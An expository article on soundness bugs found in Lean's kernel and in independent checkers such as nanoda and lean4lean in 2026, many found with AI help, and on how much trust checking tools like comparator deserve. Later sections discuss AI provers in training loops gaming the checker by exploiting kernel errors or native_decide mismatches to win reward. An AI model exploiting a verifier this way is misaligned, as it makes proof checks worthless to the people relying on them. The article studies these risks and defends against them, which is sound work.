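In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of `False` in several checkers. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, the kernel that Mario Carneiro's project aims to verify.

The result does not show that Lean is safer than Rocq, because the Rocq search had better tips from experts about where to look. A search that finds nothing shows only that the model used did not find an error with the tips it had. Between July 22 and August 21, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness errors, some of which were probably already present in March.

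That same month de Moura defended Lean's design on three grounds, all of which the events of the summer tested: the kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, independent kernels can check the same proofs, and the developers repair errors quickly.

### Two errors in July

Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean hides the contents of opaque definitions from later proofs, and the kernel had omitted a check on these definitions that it made on ordinary ones. According to Lean's release notes for July 22, only a malicious metaprogram, meaning code that runs while Lean processes a file, could exploit the error, and only from inside the kernel's process. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted there. The error did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

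The second error did get past comparator. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, which was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

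In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traced the error to nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. The kernel did not check some of the arguments in the definitions of these types. De Moura stressed that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Kumar's file also passed nanoda, but only a copy about a week out of date. Nanoda did check the arguments that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated error, and the file exploited both errors. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda error, and nanoda's developers had just fixed it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find errors like this one.

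Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from that kernel. Carneiro's consistency proof did not yet cover that code. De Moura expected that finishing the proof would have exposed the error.

### More errors in August

After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The search found six more bugs, which the developers had fixed by August 1. Lean's August 10 release notes list three as soundness errors and a fourth as a possible one. Selsam then reported three more soundness errors found with OpenAI's internal models, and the developers fixed them in Lean's August 21 release.

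| Fix released | Found by | Affected part | Other checkers | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Check on opaque definitions | Comparator unaffected | Not published |
| July 28 | Kumar, with AI assistance | Nested inductive types | Comparator and lean4lean affected, current nanoda unaffected | One hour after the report |
| August 10 | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | Lean's module system | Comparator unaffected, nanoda caught it | Fixed by August 1 |
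| August 10 | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | Recognizing types that may be propositions | Comparator affected, nanoda caught it | Fixed by August 1 |
| August 10 | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | Internal names for nested types | Comparator unaffected, nanoda caught it | Fixed by August 1 |
| August 21 | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Stored results of earlier comparisons | Nanoda caught it | Not published |
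| August 21 | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Test for whether a term is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof, lean4lean probably unaffected | Not published |
| August 21 | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Memory management in Lean's runtime | Kernels that don't use the runtime, such as nanoda, unaffected | Not published |

An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped six of the seven errors for which its result is known. That is a good record, but it covers only known errors in the official kernel. Lean's developers say in the September release notes that the three errors from August 21 can be triggered only by deliberately constructed input. These errors matter to people who check untrusted proofs, not to people compiling their own work.

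### What each check adds and assumes

Listing a theorem's axioms with `#print axioms` catches a hidden `sorry` and any invented axiom. This check assumes that the running Lean process reports the axioms accurately and that the kernel was right to accept the proof. A proof that relies on a soundness error can have an ordinary list of axioms.

Lean4checker replays the saved file in a new process, so it doesn't rely on the original process, but it assumes the file contains well-formed data. On January 4, 2026, Hanson posted a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*). The file contained a malformed number that broke the kernel's arithmetic, and `#print axioms` listed only one standard axiom. Within six hours, GasStationManager updated SafeVerify to reject the file.

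Comparator rejected Hanson's file from the start. The tool writes a proof out as plain text and reads it back, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, so the proof no longer worked. Hanson was unsure whether to call this a soundness bug. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, argued that the kernel has to assume well-formed input to be fast and that no kernel can guard against everything an attacker might put directly into its memory, which would make loading the attacker's saved file the mistake.

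Comparator compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, checks the proof's axioms, and rechecks the proof with the kernel. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool's guarantee holds only if the sandbox successfully limits what the submitted code can do and the challenge file that states the theorem, along with everything it imports, is trustworthy.

The user also must not have compiled the submitted file beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge. A training loop can easily break this condition, since it typically compiles each candidate first and runs stricter checks on those that compile. The stricter checks therefore need a clean copy of the files.

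When comparator also runs nanoda, a second kernel, its guarantee requires only that either nanoda or the official kernel is correct. Kumar's file passed because both kernels had bugs.

An attacker can get past two kernels by combining an error in one with an unrelated error in the other, as long as both errors are usable at the same time. If each kernel had a usable error on 10% of days, and those days were unrelated, both would have one on 1% of days. Shared code raises that figure, as with lean4lean's port, and so does a new model that helps people find errors in both kernels in the same month.

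### Why compiled evaluation widens the trust

Some proofs consist mainly of a long calculation. Lean's `decide` tactic has the kernel do the calculation, which can be very slow. The `native_decide` tactic instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs the code and records the answer as an axiom. Anyone who accepts such a proof also trusts Lean's compiler, its runtime and its library for large numbers, none of which the kernel checks.

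They also have to trust that each compiled function agrees with its mathematical definition. For speed, Lean often runs code that differs from the definition used in proofs, and a single disagreement is enough to produce a contradiction. The security company Trail of Bits found such a disagreement while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review method. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the compiled version of a low-level function for cutting up text gave a different result from its definition, but only in an extreme case that no ordinary program would reach. The error affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

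Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report, and the remaining disagreement took five days to resolve. The kernel had made no mistake, and `#print axioms` showed the extra axiom, so a check that allows only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

The 11 Kimina-Prover proofs that use `native_decide` may all be valid, and they show why developers are tempted to allow the tactic. But a training loop that allows it also rewards a prover for any mismatch it happens to find between a compiled function and its definition, anywhere in the library.

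### Is the kernel small enough?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few axioms and build inductive types and recursive functions on top of them, outside the kernel, so a mistake in those features cannot produce a contradiction. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) calls this approach "honest toil" and admits that it is hard work. The Collatz error supports his criticism because it was in a feature that Lean builds into its kernel. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness errors too.

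Paulson also objects to the independent kernels. Lean stores complete proofs, which takes a lot of memory, partly so that other programs can check them. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda had also wrongly accepted the Collatz file.

Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all six mistakes found with OpenAI. That does not quite answer Paulson, because people had already found the errors in the official kernel when they learned that nanoda rejected the exploits. But a training loop only needs a second kernel to reject files that exploit such errors, and nanoda mostly does.

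Fast repair is a weaker defense for training loops. Fixing the error in one hour was impressive, but that hour began when Gopinathan reported it, three days after Kumar's file became public. People examined the file because it concerned a famous conjecture, unlike the proofs in a training loop. The fix also doesn't protect developers who keep using an old version of Lean, as DeepSeek did.

Besides making repairs, Lean's developers have since added a command to Lean 4.35.0 that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, with four additional kernels available (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using fewer instructions than the official kernel,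 so the extra assurance does not slow checking.

The consistency proof assumes that a standard kind of set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so there is some circularity. However, an error in the official kernel would matter only if the proof depended on it, and other kernels can check the same proof. The larger remaining risk is a fault in the compiler or runtime used to build con-leche. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron depends on a different compiler and runtime.

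The size of projects is now a problem as well. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another project has more than 50 million. De Moura concedes that the current method of exporting a project and checking it with external kernels does not scale to that size.

### Would anyone notice a false proof?

The Collatz file is the closest thing to a test of the public bet on whether experts would spot a false proof within 48 hours. It passed comparator, but human reviewers and Claude could tell that the proof was illegitimate. The malformed definition at its core also fails when written as ordinary Lean code, because the elaborator performs the check that the kernel missed. This evidence favors the side betting on the experts.

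However, the file was short and its claim was sensational. A small exploit in millions of lines would be much harder to find, and most AI-written proofs have few readers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45 percent of which came with some Lean code. The post argues that such code is valuable evidence once someone has run the right tests, and that nobody had yet run them systematically for many of these papers.

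### Searches and training runs

People directed all of these searches. Stérin and Selsam had models work on the checkers, Hulin and Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models to find faults, and Kumar published the Collatz file under his own name. None of the public accounts describes a prover finding a kernel error during training, though it is unclear how OpenAI found all of the errors it reported.

A prover is less likely to find a kernel error during training than a model is in a deliberate search. In a deliberate search, someone can give the model the kernel's source code and ask for a proof of `False`, and the model can test partial ideas along the way, but a prover in training gets no reward for a half-finished exploit. A small prover that writes ordinary tactics is therefore unlikely to find a kernel exploit. This argument is weaker for a general-purpose model trained on Lean problems, because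 models of that kind have found such errors when asked.

Most of the known kernel errors can be exploited only through metaprogramming. De Moura argues that Lean should not restrict it, because an attacker can tamper with saved files or memory directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own. He is right about Lean as a whole, but a training loop receives only the text that the prover writes, and its developers can reject text that runs its own code. AlphaProof goes further and accepts only tactics.

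Developers can also run a second kernel over their stored proofs and record every disagreement. If one kernel rejected a proof that the other accepted, that would be the first sign of an exploit that an axiom list can't show. De Moura has asked Lean's users to report any such disagreement.
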